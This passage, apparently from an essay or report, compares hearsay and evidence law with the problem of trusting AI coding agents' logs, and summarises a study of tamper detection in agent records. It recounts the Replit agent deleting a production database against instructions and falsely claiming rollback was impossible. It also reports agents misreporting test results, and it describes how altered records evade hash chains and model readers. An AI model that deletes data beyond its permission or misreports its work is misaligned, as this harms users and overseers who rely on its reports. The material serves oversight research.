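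In *Melendez-Diaz*, prosecutors submitted three sworn certificates from state laboratory analysts to prove that some seized bags contained cocaine. No analyst testified. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the certificates were testimonial and that the defendant had a right to question the analysts. The certificates gave the result but not the tests used, so the defence could not check whether the analysts had chosen a suitable method or followed it properly. The majority rejected the argument that scientific testing is too neutral to need such questioning, because an analyst can be careless or dishonest.

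The Court distinguished such certificates from a clerk's certificate that a copy of an existing record is correct. A clerk may certify a copy in writing but may not create a new statement of fact for use against a defendant. A Rule 902(14) certificate is close to the clerk's certificate as long as it confirms only that two hashes match.

*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) concerned a drunk-driving charge and a machine's measurement of blood alcohol. The analyst who had run the test was on unpaid leave, for reasons nobody explained to the jury. The prosecution instead called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but had neither done nor watched the test. New Mexico's highest court accepted the colleague's testimony, reasoning that the absent analyst had merely copied a number from the machine.

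The US Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four. The analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched the report, that he had followed the procedure and that nothing had affected the sample. None of this was in the machine's output, and the colleague had no personal knowledge of it. In a concurring opinion, Justice Sotomayor noted that the prosecution had not offered the machine's printout alone, which would have raised a different question.

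In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested some suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory. A substitute expert read her notes and report and gave what the state called his own independent opinion about what the items were. The Court rejected the state's argument that her statements had reached the jury only to explain the basis of his opinion. It held that if an expert conveys an absent analyst's statements in support of an opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. The Court left it to the state courts to decide whether her statements were testimonial.

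Lower courts now disagree about whether experts may rely on a testimonial report without revealing its contents to the jury. According to Furman, most seem to prohibit this, and the advisory committee has postponed any change to the rule on experts' sources until the question is clearer.

The reasoning in *Smith* applies well to a monitoring model's verdict based only on the agent's own account, since the verdict has no support unless that account is true.

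### Why machine output often isn't hearsay

Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion. Courts have often concluded that output a machine generates by itself can't be hearsay, because no person asserted it.

*United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) is a clear example. The defendant, whom border agents had arrested near the Mexican border, said he had been on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court ruled that the marker was not hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically after someone typed in the coordinates. If a person had placed and labelled the marker by hand, it would have been a person's assertion. The court recognised that a program can malfunction, but treated that as a question of authentication, which Rule 901(b)(9) covers. (English courts have long started from a presumption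 that computers work correctly.)

An agent's log does not fit neatly into this division because it mixes readings, text that people typed, and sentences that a model wrote. The table applies the current wording of Rule 801 to four lines that the company might offer to prove that their contents are true.

| Line in the log | Where it came from | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `exit status 0` | The harness read it from the test process | Not hearsay, but the company must show that the harness records the status accurately |
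| "12 passed" | The test program printed it | Not hearsay, but the customer can attack the tests |
| "I tested the reset page yesterday" | A user typed it | Hearsay, so it needs an exception |
| "All tests passed" | The model wrote it | Probably not hearsay, because no person asserted it |

The treatment of the last line is odd because the user's sentence faces a hearsay obstacle that the agent's does not, although both describe something the reader did not see. The reasoning in the map case fits an exit status well, since a simple rule connects the event to the reading, but it fits the agent's sentence poorly, because a model can write "all tests passed" when no tests ran. Rule 805, which covers hearsay within hearsay, gives little protection either. When a subagent's claim passes through a main agent and a dashboard into an incident file, only the employee who wrote the file is a person,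 so there may be just one layer of hearsay to examine.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). He proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. These statements would then be inadmissible by default, and courts would use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit.

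Under that proposal, the company might argue that its log is a business record. The customer could then challenge the log under the trustworthiness condition, citing evidence such as Smyth and colleagues' finding that agents often misdescribe unfinished reviews. Furman reports that the advisory committee has so far considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. This weakens Bellin's proposal but doesn't defeat it, since courts also exclude statements by people who have died and can't be cross-examined.

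### Proposed Rule 707

The committee prefers to treat AI output like expert testimony. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It also covers AI tools that a testifying expert uses. But it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output directly, or through a witness who ran the system without knowing how it works. The committee drafted Rule 707 to apply the same standards in those cases, and published it for comment in August 2025.

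Most commentators thought the draft's term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that the existing rules already allow this.

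On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it instead. The new draft applies to "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would be entitled to reasonable notice. Under the accompanying draft note, judges would also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

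In late 2026 this is still a draft. A September 2026 report to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, lists Rules 707 and 901(c) as under consideration. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October symposium on whether either rule is needed, and according to Brinsa the committee met in Boston on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the project goes ahead, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

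The rule would also exclude much of an agent's log, because it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A monitoring model's conclusion that the repair had closed the security hole would probably qualify. "All tests passed" might well fall outside the rule, because it is a plain report of fact that a human tester could give without being an expert.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

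Admissibility determines what a jury may hear, and a court can admit a false statement. Suppose an employee guessed that "the agent skipped the reset tests" and wrote that in the incident file. If the customer offers the file against the company, the sentence is not hearsay, because Rule 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's own statements. The drafters explained that this exemption comes from the adversarial system and requires no guarantee of trustworthiness. The employee doesn't need personal knowledge of what happened. An engineer investigating the incident would have no reason to trust the sentence more just because the customer offered it in court.

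A court may also exclude a statement that is true, partly because jurors hear evidence once and might give a repeated statement too much weight. An engineer can instead keep every relayed claim, label it and return to it when better evidence turns up. Discarding the agent's closing message because it resembles hearsay would be a mistake, since it may be the only clue to which tests to look for.

The larger difference is that nobody can cross-examine an agent. An investigator can question the model afterwards, but it will generate new text from whatever is in its prompt. It may have no access to the original run, and the operator may have replaced it with a newer version. The model also has no reputation to lose and faces no penalty for perjury. The draft note to Rule 707 acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination is a concern. It suggests that opponents could point to contradictory outputs,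 and judges could warn juries not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Software allows some checks that are impossible with a human witness. An investigator can run a model a thousand times on similar tasks and measure how often it falsely reports success. A claim that tests passed can often be checked more directly. If the company kept the exact version of the code, its tests and the settings, the investigator can run the suite again without asking the agent anything. This would show whether that version of the code passes the tests, but a pass would not prove that the agent ran them before release.

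## Four failures in which one kind of claim was taken for another

In the four cases below, a court, an auditor or a software user relied on a claim without establishing how its source could have known it. Only the fourth involves an AI agent, a coding agent much like the one that repaired the login page.

### Post Office Horizon: a shortfall that nobody saw happen

Subpostmasters run most British post office branches under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. From 1999 the Post Office moved the branches to Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. It also brought its own criminal cases against subpostmasters.

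A shortfall was the result of a subtraction:

$$\text{shortfall} = \text{cash Horizon expected} - \text{cash counted in the branch}.$$

Anyone in the branch could count the cash, so the second figure was an observed claim. The first was a calculation that was right only if Horizon had recorded every transaction exactly once. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland moved £8,000 to a smaller outreach branch. Because of a fault, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the accounts showed a false shortfall of £24,000.

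Even an accurate shortfall figure does not show who lost or took the money, but the Post Office treated these figures as observations of what subpostmasters had done. It charged Josephine Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

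Fujitsu's support staff could also remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, some of these changes could look as though they came from the branch. The Post Office denied for years that such remote changes were possible.

The Post Office's inquiries into complaints could be very thin. One subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, said it had promised her MP a full investigation. The judge in the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation* said the only sign of one at the trial was Fujitsu's assurance that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". The Post Office presented this relayed claim as a finding, although Fujitsu, as the supplier, had an obvious interest in the answer.

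A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In the High Court's Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He also found that Fujitsu had the remote access that the Post Office had denied. Computer Weekly reported that he said he was greatly assisted by the testimony of Mr Roll, a former Fujitsu employee and whistleblower, and Mr Godeseth, a senior Fujitsu engineer. He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the Earth is flat". According to a news story preserved by News Sniffer, he also had "very grave concerns" about what Fujitsu employees had told other courts about known faults, and said he would refer the matter to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

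In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013 appealed against their convictions, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39. Those 39 prosecutions had depended on Horizon's reliability, with no independent evidence of a loss. The other three appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution. Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* describes the Post Office's failures to disclose evidence as remarkable and very concerning. The court quashed 12 more convictions in July 2021, as New Law Journal's *More Horizon convictions quashed* (2021) reported, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

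By then, hundreds of people had been wrongly convicted, and some had gone to prison. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. The government had paid more than £1 billion in redress by late 2025. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office had spent over £100 million defending its position, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). He added that the first case about Capture, the error-prone accounting software some branches used before Horizon, was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it.

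### The English presumption that computers work

English law once barred a party from using a computer-produced document to prove a fact unless the party showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the Law Commission's recommendation. Since 2000, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly.

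A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working. The party relying on the evidence must then prove that it was. Subpostmasters had difficulty showing a possible fault because the branch had screens and printouts, while Fujitsu had the fault records. In the Lords in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system.

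People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) states that the Post Office relied on it in its prosecutions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* (Post Office Scandal) says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Both could be right, because many subpostmasters, like Hamilton, pleaded guilty, so no court had to rule on the point. A defendant who expects the court to believe the computer has a strong reason to plead guilty. The ministry has also blamed failures to question and disclose the evidence, according to *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (New Law Journal, 2025). Repealing the presumption would not by itself have produced Fujitsu's fault records.

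Reform has been slow. The ministry ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment, as Hansard records. In March she proposed a narrower version, which would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The Conservative front bench agreed that the presumption should be removed. But Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter, understood from a meeting with the minister that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too (Hansard has both speeches). The bill became law that spring. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect in October and did not deal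 with computer evidence, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

The main argument for caution is that computer evidence is now so common. The ministry points out that section 69 would now cover text messages, emails and social media posts, and that courts use computer evidence in large numbers of driving cases. Arbuthnot replied by pointing to stricter countries that the minister had cited, such as France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. Its criminal courts still function under that rule.

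The ministry would like any reform to cover evidence that software *generates*, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device *captures*, such as a photograph or a text message. The aim is sensible, but the line is hard to draw. The ministry counts breathalyser readouts as captured, for example, even though a breathalyser has to calculate its reading. An agent's log would contain both kinds of evidence. A model's statement that "all tests passed" is clearly generated, while a harness's exit status looks more like a captured reading.

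### The Massachusetts laboratory: certificates without tests

Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. Prosecutors used the laboratory's certificates to prove that seized substances were illegal drugs. (The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz*, the 2009 case on defendants' right to question analysts, came from the same laboratory.) Each certificate was an attested claim, with a genuine signature from an identified analyst who had handled the sample. But Dookhan signed for many samples that she had not tested.

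The chemist Annie Dookhan admitted to "dry labbing" for two or three years, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014). She grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few of them and reported results as if she had tested every one. She also admitted that on at least a few occasions she contaminated a drug-free sample so that it would test positive.

The laboratory's safeguard was a test by a second chemist, but that test depended on the first chemist's work. The first chemist carried out the preliminary tests and prepared a small portion of the sample, which the second chemist ran through an instrument. If Dookhan, as the first chemist, had contaminated that portion, the instrument could work perfectly and still confirm her false result. When she had merely guessed, the instrument's result would usually match her guess, because most substances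 that police seize as cocaine are cocaine.

The certificates looked the same whether or not she had done the work, so a reader could not have found the problem in them. Her output was a warning sign. According to 2012 press reports, colleagues told the police that it was more than 500 samples a month, when most of the other chemists managed between 50 and 150. She was first caught through a custody record. In June 2011 the laboratory discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out and had forged a colleague's initials in the logbook to hide this. Her supervisors took her off testing but were slow to report the breach. The full extent of the problem emerged only after the state police took over the laboratory in 2012.

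Dookhan pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years in prison. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases connected to her work. Many of those defendants had probably possessed drugs, but nobody could reliably tell which of her certificates were based on a test, so even the accurate ones could not be trusted.

### Wirecard: bank balances that did not come from the bank

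Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. Its accounts included large sums that a trustee supposedly held in escrow for it at banks in Asia. By 2020 these sums came to €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Wirecard said the money came from business that partner companies handled for it.

The bank that holds an account can observe the balance. A trustee or the company can pass on a bank statement, but either may have an interest in what it shows, as both did in this case. Auditors therefore normally ask the bank directly.

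The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not check directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where much of the cash was supposedly held. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. If that account is right, EY treated a relayed claim as an attested one. A page with a bank's name and a balance on it looks much the same whether the bank or someone else produced it.

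After the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious, Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that the revenues from this business existed. By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents about its accounts were false. Wirecard announced on 22 June that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later.

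Shareholders in a company once worth more than €20 billion lost almost all of their investment, and lenders lost billions. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies for two years.

EY called the affair an elaborate fraud, involving several parties around the world, that even a very thorough audit might not have uncovered. This defence has some merit, since forgers can also imitate a bank's direct reply. It is less persuasive for the years in which EY had reportedly not asked the bank. When EY finally pressed the banks for confirmation in 2020, it got an answer within weeks.

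### Replit: an agent's word about its own damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live production database. Lemkin published his exchanges with the agent as he worked, and most of the news coverage relies on them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable.

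When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent made several claims, some of which he could check much more easily than others.

| The agent's claim | What Lemkin had besides the agent's word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the production data | The application, where the data was missing | True, as Replit confirmed |
| It had "panicked" on seeing empty query results | Nothing | Nobody can confirm it |
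| A rollback could not restore the data | A rollback function that he had not yet tried | False |

The third claim mattered most at that moment. The agent had not attempted a restore, so it had no observation to report. Its claim was about Replit's backup system, which Replit's engineers knew far better. Lemkin at first took the claim as a finding about the state of his data. He then tried the rollback, and it worked.

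The claim about panic has persisted longer. News stories repeated it widely, often to explain the deletion. But the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, and it is not evidence of what caused the earlier command. The usual figures for the loss, records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, also seem to come from the agent's own messages, though newspaper readers have no easy way to know this.

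Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up faults with invented data and had misreported test results, which is the familiar "tests passed" problem. Yang and colleagues found that agents' mistaken reports mostly overstate success, but the false claim about the rollback overstated the damage. A monitor that checks only for overstated success would have missed it.

The harm was small because the data was recovered. Lemkin lost time and a good deal of confidence in the product. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or overwritten the recoverable copy. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, which limits what an agent can destroy. He also said it would add a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code. Neither change makes the agent's statements about backups more reliable.

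### Labels and second sources

Accurately labelling each claim with its origin would have helped a lot in some of these cases and not at all in others.

| Case | Accurate label | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | "Agent's statement; nobody has tried a restore" | The rollback function, or Replit's staff |
| Wirecard | "Copy from the trustee; no reply from the bank" | The bank |
| Horizon | "Calculated by Horizon; Fujitsu can also change the entries" | Fujitsu's fault records, and the records of banks whose transactions the branch handled |
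| Massachusetts | "Not tested", which only Dookhan could have written | An analyst working from a fresh portion of the sample |

A label on the agent's claim would have been almost enough for Lemkin. It would not have restored the data, but it would have pointed him to the button that could. He was present, he had every reason to want the data back, and the check took one attempt. Replit could easily display such a label whenever its agent makes a claim about the platform's own functions.

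At Wirecard, a label reading "no reply from the bank" should have been enough to stop the auditor, EY, from approving the accounts, since any auditor would recognise that gap. Only the banks could settle whether the money existed, and EY needed to contact them using details it had found itself, because calling a number supplied by the trustee would add very little evidence.

Horizon needed both an accurate label and a second source. With an accurate label, defence lawyers would have known that people outside the branch could alter its accounts, which many of them never learned. They would then have had a reason to ask for Fujitsu's records, although a subpostmaster still couldn't obtain those without the Post Office's cooperation. Fujitsu was also a poor second source on its own system. A bank's record of a customer's deposit would have been better where one existed, because neither Fujitsu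 nor the Post Office wrote it. So a second source has to be available to the person whom the record harms, and preferably outside the control of the people who gain from the record.

In Massachusetts a label would have been useless, because the person filling it in was the person hiding the missing test. Random retesting would have helped, but less quickly than one might expect. Suppose that an analyst guesses every result and that a share $e$ of the guesses is wrong. The chance that $n$ random retests turn up at least one error is

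$$P = 1 - (1 - e)^n.$$

If 2% of the guesses are wrong, ten retests have only about an 18% chance of exposing the analyst, and a hundred have about an 87% chance. A supervisor would do better to look for traces that a real test leaves, such as instrument output and used chemicals, as long as the analyst can't easily fake them.

A coding agent that writes "tests passed" after a routine repair without running the tests will still be right most of the time. A team that reruns the suite will usually get the result the agent reported, and may well stop there without checking the harness's log to see whether the agent ran the tests.

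## An experiment on who can check an agent's record

The harness's log may be the only evidence that an agent ran its tests. In a study released in September 2026 and extended in November, Dai and colleagues asked whether someone who was not present at a run can check such a log. They tried three approaches: having the harness seal its own record, giving the record to careful readers, and comparing it with an account that a second writer kept outside the harness.

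*Hearsay* uses the word in its title to mean a record that only its writer backs up, a looser sense than the legal one.

### Sixteen frameworks, each with one writer

Dai and colleagues first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and SWE-agent. They looked for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks had no such record, and the other three had only an append-only log written by the framework itself. One of the three also computed a checksum over its log, but a reader would have to trust the framework for that too.

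In a follow-up scoring, fourteen of the sixteen frameworks either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted parts of the record in normal use.

A language model audited each framework three times and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A model from another company repeated the work, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. People re-judged only the verdict the models disagreed on, and they sided with the first model. The result therefore depends mostly on the models' reading of the code, although anyone can look up the lines they quoted. The audit does not cover Claude Code because its source is not public.

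Nian and colleagues got a similar result in their survey, where only two approaches had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Their standard was lower, because a log that only the harness had signed would have met it.

### A hash chain over false records

The easiest improvement for most frameworks would be to add a seal, meaning a hash chain or signature that the harness computes over its own record. To test what a seal achieves, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding tool, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs, it left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and that "every test passes". The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

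This outcome was predictable, but demonstrating it is useful because companies offer signed logs as audit trails. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, also proves that a sealed log alone cannot establish completeness.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a collector that signs session logs with a key the agent cannot use, so the agent cannot rewrite them. This solves only part of the problem, because the collector takes its input from events the harness emits or from the harness's own transcript. If the harness omits an event, the collector will sign an incomplete log.

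### Errors that nobody planted

Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it does not accept.

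Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, with GPT-5.5 as the model. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked some tool calls the model had made. Of the 412 calls in these runs, 37 were missing: 21 because the model had sent several at once, 14 because of a rejected argument, and 2 for unknown reasons.

SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, so they presumably changed nothing on the machine. An investigator may still need to know what an agent attempted, and a record with such a gap looks just like a complete one. How often these gaps occur depends on the model as well as the harness. By an automated count that misses a few cases, 4 of 28 SWE-agent records were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. Across all five harnesses in the study, the same count was 33 of 365 unaltered records, all but two from SWE-agent.

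The opposite error, in which a record contains actions the agent never took, occurred on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes records of agents that handle flight bookings for simulated customers. To grade an agent, the benchmark carries out the correct actions in the same software environment the agent used. The environment adds these actions to its list, and HAL saved that list as the record of the agent's actions.

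*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and posted a warning in October 2026 but have not changed the archived records.

A hash chain would not have caught the errors in the SWE-agent or HAL records, because nobody edited the records after they were written. In both cases, researchers found the error by comparing the record with a separate log of what the model had sent. Liu used raw model logs that HAL had also published, so comparing two logs from the same organisation can reveal a mistake if different parts of the software wrote them.

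### What readers could tell from a record

To measure how much a reader can learn from a record alone, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses work on fourteen software faults. Eight tasks re-create failures from real production incidents in small new code repositories, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, which produced 140 runs. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (140 runs) and, on three of the harnesses, with GPT-5.5 (84 runs).

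Three models served as readers. Each received the record of one run at a time, along with two files from outside the harness: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end. The reader had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault, judge whether the agent had fixed it, say whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages behind each answer.

A program then located each quoted passage and labelled its writer as the agent, the harness (when it stored a tool's output) or a party outside the harness. In the study, a citation counts as corroborated if it quotes anything other than the agent's own words. In one record, a tool's output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message began "All checks pass". Of these two, only a quotation from the tool's output counts as corroborated. This standard is generous, because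 the harness's record is the reader's only evidence of what the tool returned. Five people checked the program's labels on 100 citations and agreed with 82.

The table gives the results for the runs with Claude Sonnet 5. A panel of volunteers did some of the same tasks, and their results are majority verdicts.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
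| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% | Not measured |
| Named the fault with the record | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 runs |
| Citations the reader called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% | Not measured |
| Citations that were corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% | Not measured |
| Altered records flagged | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
| Unaltered records flagged | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

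Readers were good at naming the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 named it in 64% of runs from the two outside files alone, so the harness's record doesn't account for all of this success. But the model did just as well with the record alone as with the record and both files, so the record contained the information it needed.

#### How readers judged their own evidence

All three models overrated their evidence, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, classed 96% of its citations as resting on something other than the agent's word, when only 41% did. Many of these errors came from mistaking relayed claims for better evidence. Between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages, depending on the model, did not appear in the material.

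Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would again overrate its evidence, by at least 10 points. The gap was 30 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 47 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The problem therefore occurs in records of more than one model's work. The gap also means that a monitoring model's statement that it has "verified" part of a record is weak evidence that it looked beyond the agent's account.

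Only 16% to 22% of citations came from text written by someone outside the harness. This reflects the experiment's design more than the readers, since only two files of such text were available. Those files show what was wrong at the start and how the code changed, but not what happened in between.

#### How often readers noticed a change

To study tampering, Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each. They removed an entry from 46, changed one in 28 and added one to 41. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, given both copies side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still could, but it was right on only 61% of the pairs. The detection rates therefore apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would presumably be easier to notice.

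The share of altered records that a reader flags is of little use without the reader's false alarm rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records have been altered. At the measured rates, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 24 of these and about 49 unaltered records, so about a third of its flags would be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag about 43 of the altered records but also almost 400 unaltered ones, so only about one in ten of its flags would be correct.

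Removed entries were generally harder to notice than added ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 39% of the records with a removal and 66% of those with an addition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 22% and 80%, respectively. A reader can compare an added entry with the rest of the record, but a removal may leave no contradiction to find. The size of the altered entry made almost no difference to how often Claude Sonnet 5 flagged a record.

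The 28 false aider records show the same contrast. Dai and colleagues directly asked two of the models whether each record accurately described its run, and included accurate records for comparison.

| Record | Claude Sonnet 5 called it unfaithful | DeepSeek-V4-Pro called it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| Model's reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False claim about tests added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

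Neither model could reliably tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. When asked the direct question, Claude Sonnet 5 caught every false claim about the tests, probably because the record contained no output from the test run that the claim described. But when the researchers asked it only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own words in all 14 cases.

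Better models will probably catch more of these contradictions. They will have more trouble with a cleanly removed reply, because the record may contain no evidence that it existed.

### Comparing two accounts of the same run

The study's third approach does not depend on a reader's judgment. Dai and colleagues logged the two things a harness must do: call the model and act on the machine. One program, placed between the harness and the model, copied every request and reply. Another logged each process that started on the machine, with its exit code, and each file that changed.

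Together these logs form a ledger that the harness cannot write to. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. The hash chain is more useful here than on the harness's own record, because here it protects a record that the harness did not write.

A program then splits the record and the model side of the ledger into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. If $R$ is the set of units in the record and $L$ the set in the ledger, the program looks for two kinds of mismatch:

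$$L \setminus R \quad \text{(in the ledger but not the record)}, \qquad R \setminus L \quad \text{(in the record but not the ledger)}.$$

A mismatch of the first kind is an omission, and one of the second kind is an addition or a changed entry. For example, if the agent repairing the login page wrote "the login tests pass" and the harness recorded "all tests pass", the program would report the harness's version because it matches nothing in the ledger. The search for omissions revealed the SWE-agent gaps.

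Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting its records into units. Some formats also need exemptions, because a harness may legitimately write text that never passes between it and the model. Exemptions that are too narrow cause false alarms, while overly broad ones make the comparison miss real alterations. So it matters a great deal whether the researchers wrote the exemptions before or after seeing the records.

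#### Earlier designs with an outside log

Other researchers had already proposed parts of this approach. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe separate logs of tool-server messages, shell commands and file changes, and a script that compares these logs with the agent's own report in both directions. The comparison is meant to catch errors like one from their deployment, in which an agent reported a search in the Montreal region although its request named Ashburn. They had not yet tested the method across a range of workloads.

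The choice of what to log outside the harness affects what such a comparison can find. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an observer of shell commands misses the built-in tools that many agents use to read and edit files, so it adds the event stream that each agent product provides. When an agent only reads a file with one of these tools, the product is still the only source of the record. Edits can be checked separately against the paper's snapshots of the files before and after each run.

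#### Alterations found and false alarms

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original record at hand | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 with only those named beforehand |
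| GPT-5.5 runs, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

In the test with Claude Sonnet 5 runs, 15 of the 17 misses were SWE-agent records, which the program had checked only for omissions. This is good evidence that the comparison has to run in both directions.

The DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs were a fairer test because an auditor normally has one record and no original to compare it with. The program found 43 of 44 removals, all 28 changed entries and 38 of 43 additions. With the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had one harmless cause, which the researchers had anticipated for one record format but not for the others. Only one false alarm remained after they extended the exemptions, but they had already looked at the records by then, so that figure is weak evidence of how the program would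 do on new ones.

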